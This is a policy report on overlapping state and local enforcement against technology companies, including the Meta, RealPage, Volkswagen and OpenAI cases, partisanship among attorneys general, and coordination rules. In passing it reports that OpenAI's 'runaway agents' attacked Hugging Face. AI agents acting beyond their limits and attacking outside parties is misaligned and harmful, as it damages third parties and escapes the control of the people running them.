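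Some differences between states remain. New Mexico had already won the country's first jury verdict against Meta over child safety. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the multistate deal doesn't go as far as what his state had secured alone. Florida also stayed out, and its attorney general called the money "peanuts". *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that some of the deal's terms depend on whether Meta's rivals act too. Meta may therefore have to run a stricter version in New Mexico or extend that version to everyone. Either would cost it something, but it wouldn't have to break one order to obey another.

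### RealPage and the training of pricing models

The RealPage cases involve harder technical terms. RealPage's software uses confidential data from many landlords to give landlords daily rent recommendations (Fortune, 2025). The Justice Department and the states alleged that landlords who shared data this way were coordinating rents instead of competing. RealPage denies wrongdoing and says its use of this data has led to lower rents.

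Nine states, including California, Colorado and North Carolina, sued together with the Justice Department. They settled with Greystar, a large property manager, in November 2025 and with LivCor in June 2026, for $7 million each. The District of Columbia, Kentucky and New Jersey brought their own cases.

Enforcers agreed about pricing models using competitors' data to calculate a price, but differed over using it to train the models. In the first case, which the settlements call runtime operation, the model looks up data such as a neighboring building's rent while it calculates today's price. In training, the model learns from data such as last year's rents and no longer needs the data afterward.

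| Settlement | Other owners' private data while recommending a rent | Other owners' private data in training |
|---|---|---|
| Greystar, with nine states | Forbidden | Forbidden, even for models that predict supply or demand |
| LivCor, with nine states (terms for its own software) | Forbidden | Outside data forbidden; LivCor may pool data from buildings it serves if it leaves out rents, discounts and occupancy |
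| W.C. Smith, with the District of Columbia | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, since the ban covers software that relies on any such data |
| RealPage, with the Justice Department | Current data forbidden | Allowed if at least 12 months old |

The Greystar terms come from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025). Its definition of competitively sensitive information matches LivCor's almost word for word and covers signed rents, discounts, vacancies and the settings a landlord chooses in the software. The states reused much of this language from the federal Greystar judgment, which the U.S. Department of Justice has published. Because the definitions are so similar, a landlord's engineers can build one filter for "nonpublic data" instead of several.

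The same nine states gave Greystar and LivCor different training rules, so disagreement among offices can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that LivCor has its own pricing software and needed terms for building it. Greystar also had to stay away from RealPage's user meetings, where landlords could talk to one another. LivCor has no such ban, but it can't exchange private data at industry meetings.

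The states' terms differ more sharply from the federal government's. On its own, the states' training ban would keep a Greystar building in Denver from using a RealPage model trained on competitors' year-old data, even though the federal settlement allows that model. But both state judgments let the landlord use any product that complies with the federal RealPage judgment, so the ban doesn't apply to those products. Greystar's judgment would also have required compliance with a separate agreement between RealPage and the states if the parties had filed one by January 5, 2026. The states were still suing RealPage that October.

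The District of Columbia apparently set stricter terms. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Secures Over $1 Million from District Landlord* describes a ban on software that relies on any confidential data from other companies, and mentions no exception for software that meets the federal terms. W.C. Smith may therefore be unable to use software in Washington that Greystar can use in Charlotte. RealPage could serve both by offering a version that uses only public data and each landlord's own records. New York's legislature went further and banned setting rents based on the recommendations of certain algorithms, and RealPage has challenged the law under the First Amendment, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. That difference comes from legislators and would exist even if New York had a single prosecutor.

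The LivCor settlement also limits duplicate work. The states and the Justice Department share a total of 40 hours for voluntary employee interviews, and LivCor sends both the same compliance reports. If the department decides not to seek an outside monitor, the states can ask the court to appoint one on the same terms, so they serve as a backup without adding a second inspection regime in the meantime.

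### Volkswagen and the two counties

Starting in 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized an emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. After federal regulators exposed the scheme in 2015, the company agreed to pay more than $20 billion in U.S. penalties, buybacks and environmental spending. Hillsborough County in Florida and Salt Lake County in Utah sued for their own penalties under local rules against tampering with a car's emission controls. Those penalties applied per car per day and could in theory have reached $30.6 million a day, or $11.2 billion a year.

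A trial judge dismissed the counties' claims in 2018. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, revived half of them in June 2020. It held that the Clean Air Act barred the counties from penalizing software that Volkswagen had installed before selling the cars, because the act largely reserves emission standards for new vehicles to the federal government. But Volkswagen had also updated the software in customers' cars during recalls and routine maintenance, and some of those updates made the cheating more effective. The court found nothing in the act that stopped a county from punishing this. It acknowledged that the result might be "staggering liability", but said Congress could not have anticipated that a manufacturer would tamper with its customers' cars to make them pollute more. The counties hadn't signed the national settlement, so it didn't protect Volkswagen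 from them.

The Ohio Supreme Court reached the same conclusion a year later in a suit by that state's attorney general, although appeals courts in Minnesota and Tennessee had dismissed similar claims. In November 2021 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Volkswagen's appeals. Volkswagen had calculated that Ohio's penalties could come to $350 million a day, but Ohio settled in 2022 for $3.5 million.

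No court has awarded the counties anything close to $11.2 billion. The theoretical maximum is a poor guide to what a company will pay, but it gives a small office bargaining power because no board of directors wants to risk a judgment based on that figure. The case is also a warning to AI companies, which change products that customers already use far more often than a carmaker does. However, the ruling depends on the wording of the Clean Air Act, so it wouldn't decide a case about a chatbot.

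### One update, counted several times

Suppose a chatbot company releases one update that shares users' conversations with advertisers, while its website still promises that the company never shares them. The update reaches 200,000 users in three states, and each state's attorney general counts one violation per user.

| State | Users | Maximum per violation | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 100,000 | $2,500 | $250 million |
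| State B | 80,000 | $10,000 | $800 million |
| State C | 20,000 | $1,000 | $20 million |
| All three | 200,000 | | $1.07 billion |

If each state instead counted the update as one violation, the three maximums would add up to $13,500. The counting rule therefore affects the total penalty far more than the number of offices does. A single national enforcer allowed to collect $2,500 for each of the 200,000 users could still seek $500 million.

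Each of the three states counts only its own residents, so they aren't punishing the company for the same injuries. If a California district attorney then seeks penalties for the same 100,000 Californians the state already counted, the nominal total rises by another $250 million. Only this second situation is double punishment in the ordinary sense, though critics of repeated penalties often treat the two alike.

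Judges can reduce the amounts, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But a judge in State C may look only at State C's $20 million, which seems modest alone but not when added to the amounts in the other cases. Settlements are usually far lower than the maximum, as General Motors' was in California.

### What one judgment does to another office's claim

A judgment generally binds only the parties to the case and the people they represent, so other states can still sue after one state settles. Greystar, for example, settled with nine states but remained a defendant in New Jersey's suit over the same software.

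A federal settlement doesn't automatically end state claims either. In a statement that RealPage published, its lawyer thanked the Justice Department for its "willingness to bless the legality" of the company's product changes under federal antitrust law. RealPage then argued that the federal deal left the court nothing to decide on the nine states' claims, and the states urged the judge to disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The judge refused to dismiss the case, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reported on October 2.

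Private settlements can take away part of a state's case. Renters sued RealPage and many landlords in a class action, and a court approved nearly $360 million for them, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia had tried to intervene because they feared the deals would limit their own cases. In July 2026 Judge Waverly Crenshaw called that fear "more imagined than real" because the deals left the states free to seek fines and injunctions, MLex (2026) reported. But the deals bar the attorneys general from suing on behalf of their residents, according to Law360's *IN RE*, a running summary of the litigation. This distinction makes sense because renters who accept money for an overcharge shouldn't collect it again through the attorney general, while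 the right to seek a fine belongs to the state.

The wording of a settlement can also leave its effect uncertain. In the LivCor settlement, the nine states gave up their claims for penalties and injunctions but kept their claims for damages. In another clause, however, they promised not to start "any action" over the same conduct, so a judge may have to decide which clause controls. The Meta settlement has a clearer limit. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

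Inside California, every office sues for the same plaintiff, the People, so a company that has paid penalties for 100,000 violations could argue strongly that the People can't collect for them twice. The court left that question open in *Abbott*, and under *Hy-Lond* one county can't sign away the powers of the others.

### The evidence on each side

The most vocal critics of overlapping enforcement have their own interests, or those of clients or members, to protect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute speaks for businesses, including ones that attorneys general sue. RealPage and Volkswagen were defending themselves. Firms such as Gibson Dunn represent defendants, and Fenwick, Taft and Baker McKenzie sell compliance advice, which is worth more to clients who are worried about enforcement. The critics may still be right, but their interests are a reason to prefer evidence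 that doesn't depend on their word.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling is the best such evidence, because judges with no stake in the outcome recognized that two counties could add "staggering" penalties to a national settlement and found that federal law only partly prevented it. The RealPage litigation adds evidence that defendants face repeated costs. RealPage and its landlord clients failed to get Kentucky's federal antitrust claims dismissed in February 2026 (Vickers 2026, *Kentucky AG beats RealPage, landlords' motion to dismiss US antitrust claims*), and mostly failed again in New Jersey that May (Koenig 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). The District of Columbia has pursued landlords one or two at a time, collecting $1.05 million from W.C. Smith, $1.4 million from two landlords (D.C. Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Secures $1.4 Million from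 Two DC Landlords*), and $9.3 million from two more (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

Defenders of overlapping enforcement can cite some of the same record. The judges in the Kentucky, New Jersey and nine-state cases all let most or all of the challenged claims continue, so the courts have so far agreed on the central question. Fifty-one attorneys general accepted one list of product changes from Meta. Nine states wrote a stricter training rule for landlords but agreed in the same document to accept the federal one. New Mexico insisted on its own trial and thereby won protections that its attorney general says the larger group didn't get. Most of these defenders are enforcers praising their own work, and their offices often keep part of the money they recover, but anyone can read the terms and compare them.

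Evidence from finished settlements is biased toward the defenders' view because settlements contain only terms that a company was willing to accept, and companies rarely accept two orders they can't both obey. Court files also don't show when a developer kept a useful product off the market because it couldn't predict which bias test an office would apply. However, critics have yet to identify an AI company that is under two judgments prescribing different tests for the same model.

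## Is enforcement politicized?

Party politics clearly shaped at least one state action on AI. In July 2025, Missouri's AG demanded internal records from four companies after chatbots ranked President Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The motives behind the larger cases are harder to judge. Nine of the twelve AGs suing OpenAI are Republicans, but AGs of both parties signed the same warnings to chatbot companies. Three of those nine offices will pass to Democrats in January 2027, and how the new AGs handle the suits should be better evidence of motive than the complaints are.

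### What "politicized" can mean

Most states elect their AG partly so that the office will respond to the public. If parents in Iowa worry about chatbots and Iowa's AG sues a chatbot company, the system is working as designed. People who complain about politicized enforcement usually object to other conduct, such as choosing a company because its owner supports the other party, filing a lawsuit just before an election, or sparing a company that donates to campaigns. A single lawsuit rarely shows which of these happened, so researchers have to look for patterns across many decisions.

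| Motive | Evidence that would point to it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan targeting | The office pursues the other party's allies and ignores companies that did the same thing | The companies it ignored behaved differently |
| Election timing | Filings bunch up before elections, though the evidence was ready long before | Something newsworthy happened in the same months |
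| Favors for donors | The office investigates donors less often than similar companies that gave nothing | Companies give to officials who already agree with them |
| Responding to voters | Priorities follow residents' complaints, whichever party benefits | The official stirred up the concern first |

Favors for donors are the hardest to detect, because a case that nobody files leaves few records. In September 2013, the office of Florida's attorney general, Pam Bondi, said it was reviewing a fraud suit that New York had filed against Trump University. Days later, Donald Trump's foundation gave $25,000 to a group supporting Bondi's campaign, and Florida never sued. Bondi denied any connection, and a Florida prosecutor concluded in 2017 that the evidence didn't justify a bribery investigation. The gift may not have affected Florida's decision. Florida's inaction also didn't stop New York's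 Democratic attorney general from pursuing the suit, and in 2016 Trump agreed to pay $25 million to settle it and two class actions.

### Research on motives

*The Use and Misuse of Consumer Protection Enforcement Authority* (Horton, 2025), a law journal article, makes the critics' case that AGs have become more willing to bring suits that serve their own political interests, as the office has come to look like a stepping stone to governor or senator. Horton examines one AG from each party. Ken Paxton of Texas, a Republican, took legal action against Annunciation House, a Catholic charity in El Paso that shelters migrants. Rob Bonta of California, a Democrat, sued Exxon Mobil over its claims about recycling plastic. Horton picked these two cases for their aggressiveness, so they can illustrate misuse but can't show how common it is.

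Horton also explains why little restrains an AG. Governors can remove the AG at will only in Alaska and Wyoming, and courts generally leave the decision to sue to the AG alone. That leaves voters, and Horton doubts they know enough about the office to control it. In all ten states that elected an AG in 2024, fewer people voted in that race than in the presidential race. This is weak evidence, since almost every race lower on the ballot draws fewer votes.

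The political scientist Paul Nolette argued in the 2015 book *Federalism on Trial* that AGs use joint lawsuits to make national policy, for example by negotiating rules for drug companies that no legislature had passed. By Nolette's count, states filed about 160 multistate suits against the federal government during Trump's first term, roughly twice as many as in President Obama's eight years, and AGs from the opposing party brought most of them. Joint cases against companies have been much more bipartisan, so counting the two types together makes consumer enforcement look more partisan than it is.

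Colin Provost, another political scientist, has studied which AGs join multistate consumer suits and how ambition affects that choice, including in a 2010 article titled "When Is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?" If AGs in liberal states joined more suits, it would be hard to tell statistically whether they were following their party or their voters, because the two agree in most states. The most informative cases are AGs whose party differs from their state's usual majority, but there are few of them. The effect of ambition is also ambiguous, because someone who hopes to be governor has good reason both to bring popular cases and to avoid losing weak ones.

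The legal scholar Margaret Lemos described a conflict of interest unrelated to party. In "Aggregate Litigation Goes Public" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2012), she compared AGs who sue on behalf of consumers to class-action lawyers, because both settle the claims of thousands of people who never hired them. Members of a class usually get notice, a chance to opt out and a judge who asks whether the lawyer represents them adequately, while consumers in an AG's case often get none of these. An AG also has to consider taxpayers, state agencies and local employers. An AG who wanted to announce a result quickly could accept small refunds, and the people owed the money might have no say. Lemos described these incentives but didn't measure how often AGs give in to them.

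Cox and colleagues found that state strategies stayed much the same from 2014 to 2018, despite many new leaders. This is some indirect evidence that an AG's personal politics don't decide how the office enforces the law. But the researchers classified states by the number and size of their cases, so an office could have switched from targeting one party's opponents to targeting the other's without changing category.

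Recent enforcement in consumer finance and privacy also crosses party lines. *Bipartisan Enforcement Is Rising In Consumer Finance*, by Hudson Cook, a law firm that advises lenders, calls Republican-led Texas probably the most aggressive state privacy enforcer of 2025. Several Republican AGs have also used a federal rule that makes lenders responsible for a seller's misconduct, a legal theory the firm considers aggressive. But the parties organize separately. In December 2025 the Democratic Attorneys General Association hired Rohit Chopra, who had led the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under President Biden, to recommend enforcement priorities. The association now advises AGs on which cases to bring as well as helping Democrats win office.

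### Two kinds of alleged bias in AI

Missouri's inquiry began after somebody asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." Attorney General Andrew Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta on July 9, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*. His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* reports that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Trump last. It doesn't report that Microsoft's Copilot did, although Microsoft also received a letter.

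Bailey's legal theory was that a company could violate Missouri's consumer law by deceiving customers if it advertised its chatbot as neutral but secretly trained it to favor one side. He demanded that the companies explain whether they coach their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently, and that they hand over all internal records on how they select or censor inputs.

An investigator could build a sound case of this kind by starting with a specific promise of neutrality, asking the chatbot matched questions about politicians of both parties hundreds of times, and then looking in the company's records for tests that contradicted the promise. Bailey started from one question, which asked for an opinion. There is no correct ranking to compare the answers with, so the answers alone can't prove that anyone lied. Bailey also described the problem as "censorship targeted at our President",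 which reads more like loyalty than concern about what Missourians had bought.

Bailey's critics had different political views. The libertarian magazine Reason accused him of harassing companies for failing to spread pro-Trump propaganda. The technology newsletter Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed to a contradiction within the Republican Party. Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to learn whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products, while Bailey was in effect complaining that companies hadn't censored enough. Bailey left for a senior job at the FBI two months after sending the letters. No state appears to have sued an AI company over ideological bias.

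Democrats have concentrated on a different kind of bias. Massachusetts AG Andrea Campbell, a Democrat, brought the Earnest case over lending models that allegedly penalized Black and Hispanic applicants. Hudson Cook expects Democratic AGs to pursue algorithmic bias through joint investigations. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to disparate impact cases. Since then, disparate impact enforcement has depended mostly on states, and those most interested in it are run by Democrats.

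The two kinds of case differ in the strength of their evidence. Massachusetts investigated rejected loans and wrong explanations, which are harms to particular people that an investigator could document. Missouri's announcement identified no customer who had lost anything. But party still influences which biases an office looks for. A convincing sign of neutrality would be a Republican attorney general questioning a chatbot that ranked a Democrat last, or a Democratic attorney general suing over a hiring model that disadvantaged men. Neither seems to have happened yet.

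This could eventually create the conflicting standards that companies fear. For example, a Democratic AG might press a hiring vendor to close the gap in scores between Black and White applicants. The easiest fix would be to adjust scores by race, but federal law has banned this in employment tests since 1991, and a Republican AG might sue over it. The vendor could still satisfy both offices by finding a model that predicts job performance equally well with a smaller gap, though whether such a model exists is a technical question rather than a political one.

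### The party mix of the AI coalitions

AGs of both parties have warned AI companies about harm to children. In September 2023, 54 AGs, nearly every AG in the country, asked Congress to set up a commission on AI and child exploitation, according to Bloomberg Government. Two AGs from each party led the December 2025 letter about chatbots. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, lists the states that signed it. The table compares those states with the states suing OpenAI, counting AGs appointed by a governor under the governor's party.

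| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 letter (plus three territories) | 21 | 18 |
| Eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| All twelve states suing OpenAI | 9 | 3 |
| The same twelve states after January 2027 | 6 | 6 |

News reports disagreed on whether the eight October suits against OpenAI were partisan. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) described "a notable partisan cast" because only Arizona's suit was brought by a Democrat. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) called the suits part of a bipartisan effort.

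Republicans held 27 of the 50 state AG offices that October. A random draw of eight states would include at least seven with Republican AGs about 4 percent of the time, and a random draw of twelve would include at least nine about 9 percent of the time. The Republican lean is therefore noticeable among the eight states and modest among the twelve. The eight states also share outside lawyers, so they didn't make eight separate decisions. Lawyers who had already worked with one Republican office might have found it easier to recruit others.

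Newsroom America also reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI. Democrats held only 23 state AG offices and the District of Columbia's, so at least 18 of the 42 must have had Republican AGs. The parties may disagree less about whether OpenAI deserves scrutiny than about whether to sue before the joint investigation ends.

The timing looks more political than the choice of target. The eight states sued 20 days before the November 3 election, and Texas sued 11 days before it, while Paxton was running for the US Senate. So nine of the twelve suits were filed in the last three weeks of the campaign. But Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the October suits followed Meta's settlement over children's safety, which had shown in August how much such cases could win. OpenAI's runaway agents had attacked Hugging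 Face in July. An office that began drafting after those two events could easily have been ready in October even without an election. California and Oregon sued about two weeks after the election.

AGs also sometimes rush to file before they leave office. Virginia's Republican AG, Jason Miyares, sued several companies involved in solar panel loans on January 16, 2026, his last day, instead of leaving the case to his Democratic successor. He might have wanted credit, or to make the case harder to drop.

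### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won the attorney general's (AG's) office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Alaska's will also change hands, because its new Democratic governor appoints the AG. About seven in ten Americans will then live in a state with a Democratic AG, according to NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026).

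Iowa, Kansas and Texas are suing OpenAI. None of the three states' newly elected attorneys general has announced plans to drop the suit, and their statements about consumer protection suggest they might continue it. Rosenzweig-Ziff (2026), in *Democratic wins in state AG races give Trump a new headache*, reports that Iowa's Nate Willems has promised to revive the office's consumer protection division. Chris Mann of Kansas wants to move the office "away from political agendas" and will review all of his predecessor's lawsuits. Nathan Johnson of Texas wants more antitrust and consumer protection work, but will first have to rebuild a staff that lost many people under Paxton.

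If all three keep their suits, it would be hard to argue that the suits served only Republican interests. Dropping one would be harder to interpret. Johnson might reasonably conclude, for example, that Texas shouldn't ask a court to approve each new model, but still think that OpenAI had deceived Texans. He could then narrow the case without dropping it.

Johnson will also review Paxton's claims linking over-the-counter medication to autism. Texas sued the makers of Tylenol in October 2025 under its general consumer law, alleging that they had hidden the danger of taking the drug during pregnancy. President Trump had endorsed the link a month earlier, and major medical organizations reject the claim that the drug causes autism. The state's accusation of deception depended on a disputed scientific claim that one party's leader had taken up. An AI developer's statements about accuracy or bias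 could be challenged in the same way. One AG might accept a vendor's bias test and the next might call it deceptive, even if neither the law nor the evidence had changed.

A Democratic majority among AGs won't necessarily make enforcement more partisan. Swain Wood, a lawyer at WilmerHale who once worked for North Carolina's Democratic AG, told NPR that he expects more bipartisan coalitions on economic issues. New AGs in closely divided states need Republican votes to be reelected, so they may benefit more from a popular case against a technology company than from one that only their own party likes.

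### Legal limits on retaliation

A company usually cannot defend itself by pointing to the attorney general's motive. If it deceived its customers, a judge will seldom excuse it because the attorney general dislikes its owner. The main exception is the First Amendment, which forbids officials from punishing people for protected speech.

The leading recent ruling concerns Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social media platform, had appeared beside antisemitic posts. Four days later, X sued and Paxton opened an investigation under Texas' consumer law. His office soon sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand covering its funding, its internal operations and its communications with X's employees and advertisers. Media Matters had no significant ties to Texas.

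Media Matters sued Paxton in Washington, D.C., and won a preliminary injunction, which the federal appeals court there upheld. Judge Edwards (2025), in *Media Matters for America v. Paxton*, explained what a plaintiff has to prove:

- the plaintiff engaged in speech that the First Amendment protects;
- the official responded with something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again;
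- the speech caused the official to act.

Plaintiffs often struggle to prove the last of these, but Paxton's own press release tied the investigation to the article and called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization". He also urged other AGs to investigate it. Media Matters documented the harm as well. Its editors had declined to publish two of the reporter's articles, and outside groups had limited their work with it.

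The ruling may help other targets less than it appears to. Paxton's lawyers didn't properly contest the second and third points on appeal, so the court never had to weigh a serious defense of his motives. A more careful attorney general would keep quiet about politics and cite consumer complaints. Twitter had already lost a similar case in 2022, over a demand Paxton sent after it banned Trump. The federal appeals court for the western states found Twitter's claims about the effect on its speech too vague.

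Missouri's AG investigated Media Matters as well, and a federal judge blocked his demand in 2024.

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made it easier for some targets of state enforcement to get into federal court. The case began three years earlier, when New Jersey's Democratic attorney general sent a subpoena to First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and doesn't provide abortions. The subpoena demanded 28 categories of documents, including the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of most donors. Nobody had complained to the state about the group, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026).

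The lower courts dismissed First Choice's suit because no state court had yet ordered the group to hand anything over. The AG argued that a subpoena without such an order hurts nobody. The justices unanimously disagreed, reasoning that donors may stop giving as soon as they learn the state wants their names. It didn't matter that one of the group's donation pages was exempt from the demand, or that a court might keep the names confidential.

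The ruling settles when a target can sue but leaves open whether New Jersey's subpoena was lawful, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* emphasizes. Fritze points out in *Supreme Court lets faith-based pregnancy centers fight subpoena on First Amendment grounds* that the ruling may help groups on both the left and the right. The law firm King & Spalding considers it a potentially powerful tool against civil investigative demands too, especially those that burden speech or association (*First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, 2026).

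An AI company could use these rulings against only some demands. Safety test results that contradict an advertisement don't reveal anyone's political associations, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. First Choice's argument would fit better if a state demanded the names of outside researchers who had criticized the governor, or of users who had asked a chatbot about abortion.

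Missouri's letters were more like the Media Matters case. Bailey objected to what the chatbots had said about a politician, and his announcement stated his reasons almost as openly as Paxton's had. The companies would still have had to show that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, which courts haven't settled. They would also have had to describe actual harm, such as engineers changing how a model discusses Trump for fear of the state, which few companies would want to admit in public.

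### One federal agency or fifty state offices

A federal agency can retaliate too. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Media Matters its own demand for the group's financial statements, its analyses of social media advertising, and the data and code behind them (D.C. Circuit, 2025). A trial judge blocked the demand that August, and the FTC appealed. Giving all enforcement to one national agency therefore wouldn't have protected Media Matters, though the group would have faced one investigation instead of three.

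Dividing enforcement among many prosecutors makes it more likely that at least one will abuse it. If each of the fifty AGs independently has a 5 percent chance of opening a politically motivated investigation of a particular AI company in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 92 percent. With a single agency that behaves like the average AG, the chance is 5 percent.

Having many enforcers also makes it much harder for politics to stop a justified case, even though AGs of the same party often act together. Suppose the Republican and Democratic AGs each act as a single bloc, and each bloc has an independent 30 percent chance of dropping the case. Both would drop it only 9 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single national agency with the same chance of dropping it. One president's appointees control the decision at the FTC, while each party always holds some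 of the state offices.

Recent consumer finance enforcement fits this pattern. The Trump administration sharply reduced the work of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025 and reversed its rules for "buy now, pay later" loans. That December, seven AGs asked the six largest providers of those loans for information about their fees and how they handle disputes. Hudson Cook found that Republican AGs also kept bringing consumer finance cases, so not every Republican office followed the federal retreat.

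A state's mistake usually does less harm than a national agency's, because a state generally collects penalties only for its own residents. But orders like the injunction Florida is seeking against OpenAI can affect users in every state, and voters elsewhere can't remove a Florida official who asks for too much.

Courts can correct too much enforcement more easily than too little. A judge can block a retaliatory demand for documents, but can almost never order an AG to sue a company that deserves it. When one office fails to act, the practical remedy is usually for another office to do so. This favors spreading enforcement across many offices, provided that targets can afford to go to court. Media Matters waited until April 2024 for its injunction against Paxton and until May 2025 for the appeals court to uphold it, and cut back its reporting in the meantime. OpenAI can pay for that kind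 of litigation in several states at once, but a startup with five employees would probably hand over the documents.

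## Which arrangements could reduce conflict, and would federal preemption do better?

Within a state, the most promising fix is probably to require local prosecutors to tell the attorney general (AG) before they sue, and to let them go ahead if the AG does nothing. This rule would prevent surprises and block few cases. Conflict between states is harder to fix because no state can make another defer to it. Congress could fix it by replacing state AI laws with a federal one, but it had passed no such statute by early December 2026. The leading bill would displace California's and New York's laws on frontier developers and let state AGs enforce the federal replacement. It would do little about companies' stronger complaint, that many offices can seek penalties for the same deceptive statement under general consumer law.

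### Rules for a state's own prosecutors

A legislature can end conflict among its own offices by letting only the AG sue, as Texas did in its AI act. The company then negotiates with one office, and a settlement ends the state's claims. But exclusive enforcement has no effect on the other 49 states, and it gives up every case the AG would not have brought. San Francisco might never have sued the "nudify" websites under such a rule. The loss is largest where local offices have their own ways of learning about violations. Whether the state enforces the law at all also depends on one official's politics, budget or caseload.

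A notice rule gives up much less. In *Abbott*, Justice Kruger proposed sending the AG a copy of the complaint. Notice before filing would help more, because the offices could still divide the work. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law requiring warnings about toxic chemicals, offers a model. A private group that wants to sue under it must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the AG and the local prosecutors where the violation occurred. The group can then sue unless the AG or one of those prosecutors has filed a case and is pursuing it diligently.

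The legislature could apply the same idea to district attorneys who seek statewide penalties. Trinity County's district attorney would have had to tell the AG about the Volkswagen suit in advance, and the AG could have explained that a much larger case was under way. But an AG who wants to protect a company would also get an early warning, and could use the power to take over a district attorney's case to bury it. Requiring the AG to publish reasons for a takeover would at least make this visible. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies, because a request to take down sexual deepfakes of a child can't wait 60 days.

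Florida divides consumer cases by geography. Each of its 20 judicial circuits elects a state attorney, the equivalent of a district attorney. The state attorney enforces the state's UDAP law when a violation occurs in or affects that circuit. The AG enforces it when the violation occurs in or affects more than one circuit, when the state attorney defers in writing, or when the state attorney fails to act within 90 days of a written complaint.

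This makes sense for a dishonest car dealer in Tampa, because the local office gets the first chance and the AG can step in 90 days later. For a chatbot, it gives the AG close to exclusive enforcement power, since almost any violation affects users in all 20 circuits. The wording leaves some room for a state attorney to claim the case, because a violation that affects all 20 circuits also affects each one. The rule also has no provision for passing a statewide case to a state attorney if the AG ignores it for 90 days. A legislature adopting Florida's approach could add one, so that the AG gets the first chance at statewide cases and local offices get the second.

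These rules decide who sues, while a credit rule would subtract what a company has already paid from any later penalty for the same violations. Suppose a district attorney settles with a company for $3 million over conduct throughout California, and the AG later persuades a judge that the right penalty is $10 million. With a credit, the company owes another $7 million. It doesn't pay twice for the same violations, and the county's settlement doesn't stop the AG from seeking the full penalty. A credit also makes a cheap settlement with a friendly county less attractive, because the settlement reduces a later penalty only by the amount paid.

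The US Justice Department has had a mild version since 2018. Under its policy, federal lawyers should consider what a company is paying other enforcers for the same misconduct, but companies can't enforce the policy in court. A firm credit could discourage the second office from bringing a case, since it may do most of the work and collect only the difference. A full credit would also make little sense between states, because a penalty for deceiving people in Ohio doesn't cover people in Oregon. An Oregon judge could still consider the combined total when deciding how much more is needed to deter the company.

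### Who can give up a claim?

A company that settles usually cares as much about ending the dispute as about the amount it pays. Pennsylvania prosecutors spent years arguing over which of them could promise that a settlement would end the dispute.

Pennsylvania's consumer law lets either the AG or a district attorney sue in the name of the Commonwealth. Larry Krasner, the district attorney of Philadelphia, and Stephen Zappala, the district attorney of the county that includes Pittsburgh, had used it to sue opioid companies. In July 2021 the AG, Josh Shapiro, joined a $26 billion national settlement with Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors, worth about $1 billion to Pennsylvania over as long as 18 years. The companies wanted releases that covered the district attorneys' claims too. Krasner and Zappala thought the deal was too small and asked a state court to declare that Shapiro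 couldn't give up their cases.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. The legislature had given district attorneys their own power to sue, and district attorneys answer to their own voters. But the plaintiff in all of these cases was the Commonwealth, and the AG is its chief law officer. The Commonwealth Court ruled for the AG in January 2024, two and a half years after the settlement. It is an intermediate court, so the companies still couldn't be sure the ruling was final.

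Whether the state attorney general (AG) should be able to release local claims is a close policy question. An AG who has that power and is in a hurry can give up a strong local case for a modest statewide deal. If the AG lacks it, each of 67 district attorneys can hold out for more, and a company will offer the AG less because it has to reserve money for them. Leaving the question open is worse than either answer, because nobody can work out what a settlement is worth. In California, a county can't bind the AG under *Hy-Lond*, but whether the AG can bind a county is unsettled.

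In 2021, while New York's opioid cases were still going on, its legislature barred local governments from pursuing claims that the attorney general had released in a statewide settlement. The release also ended any local suit over those claims filed after June 30, 2019, but older suits could continue. A general law for consumer cases could set such a rule before anyone has sued. It would specify which claims the attorney general can release, require notice to every local office with a pending case, and let a judge hear their objections before approving the settlement.

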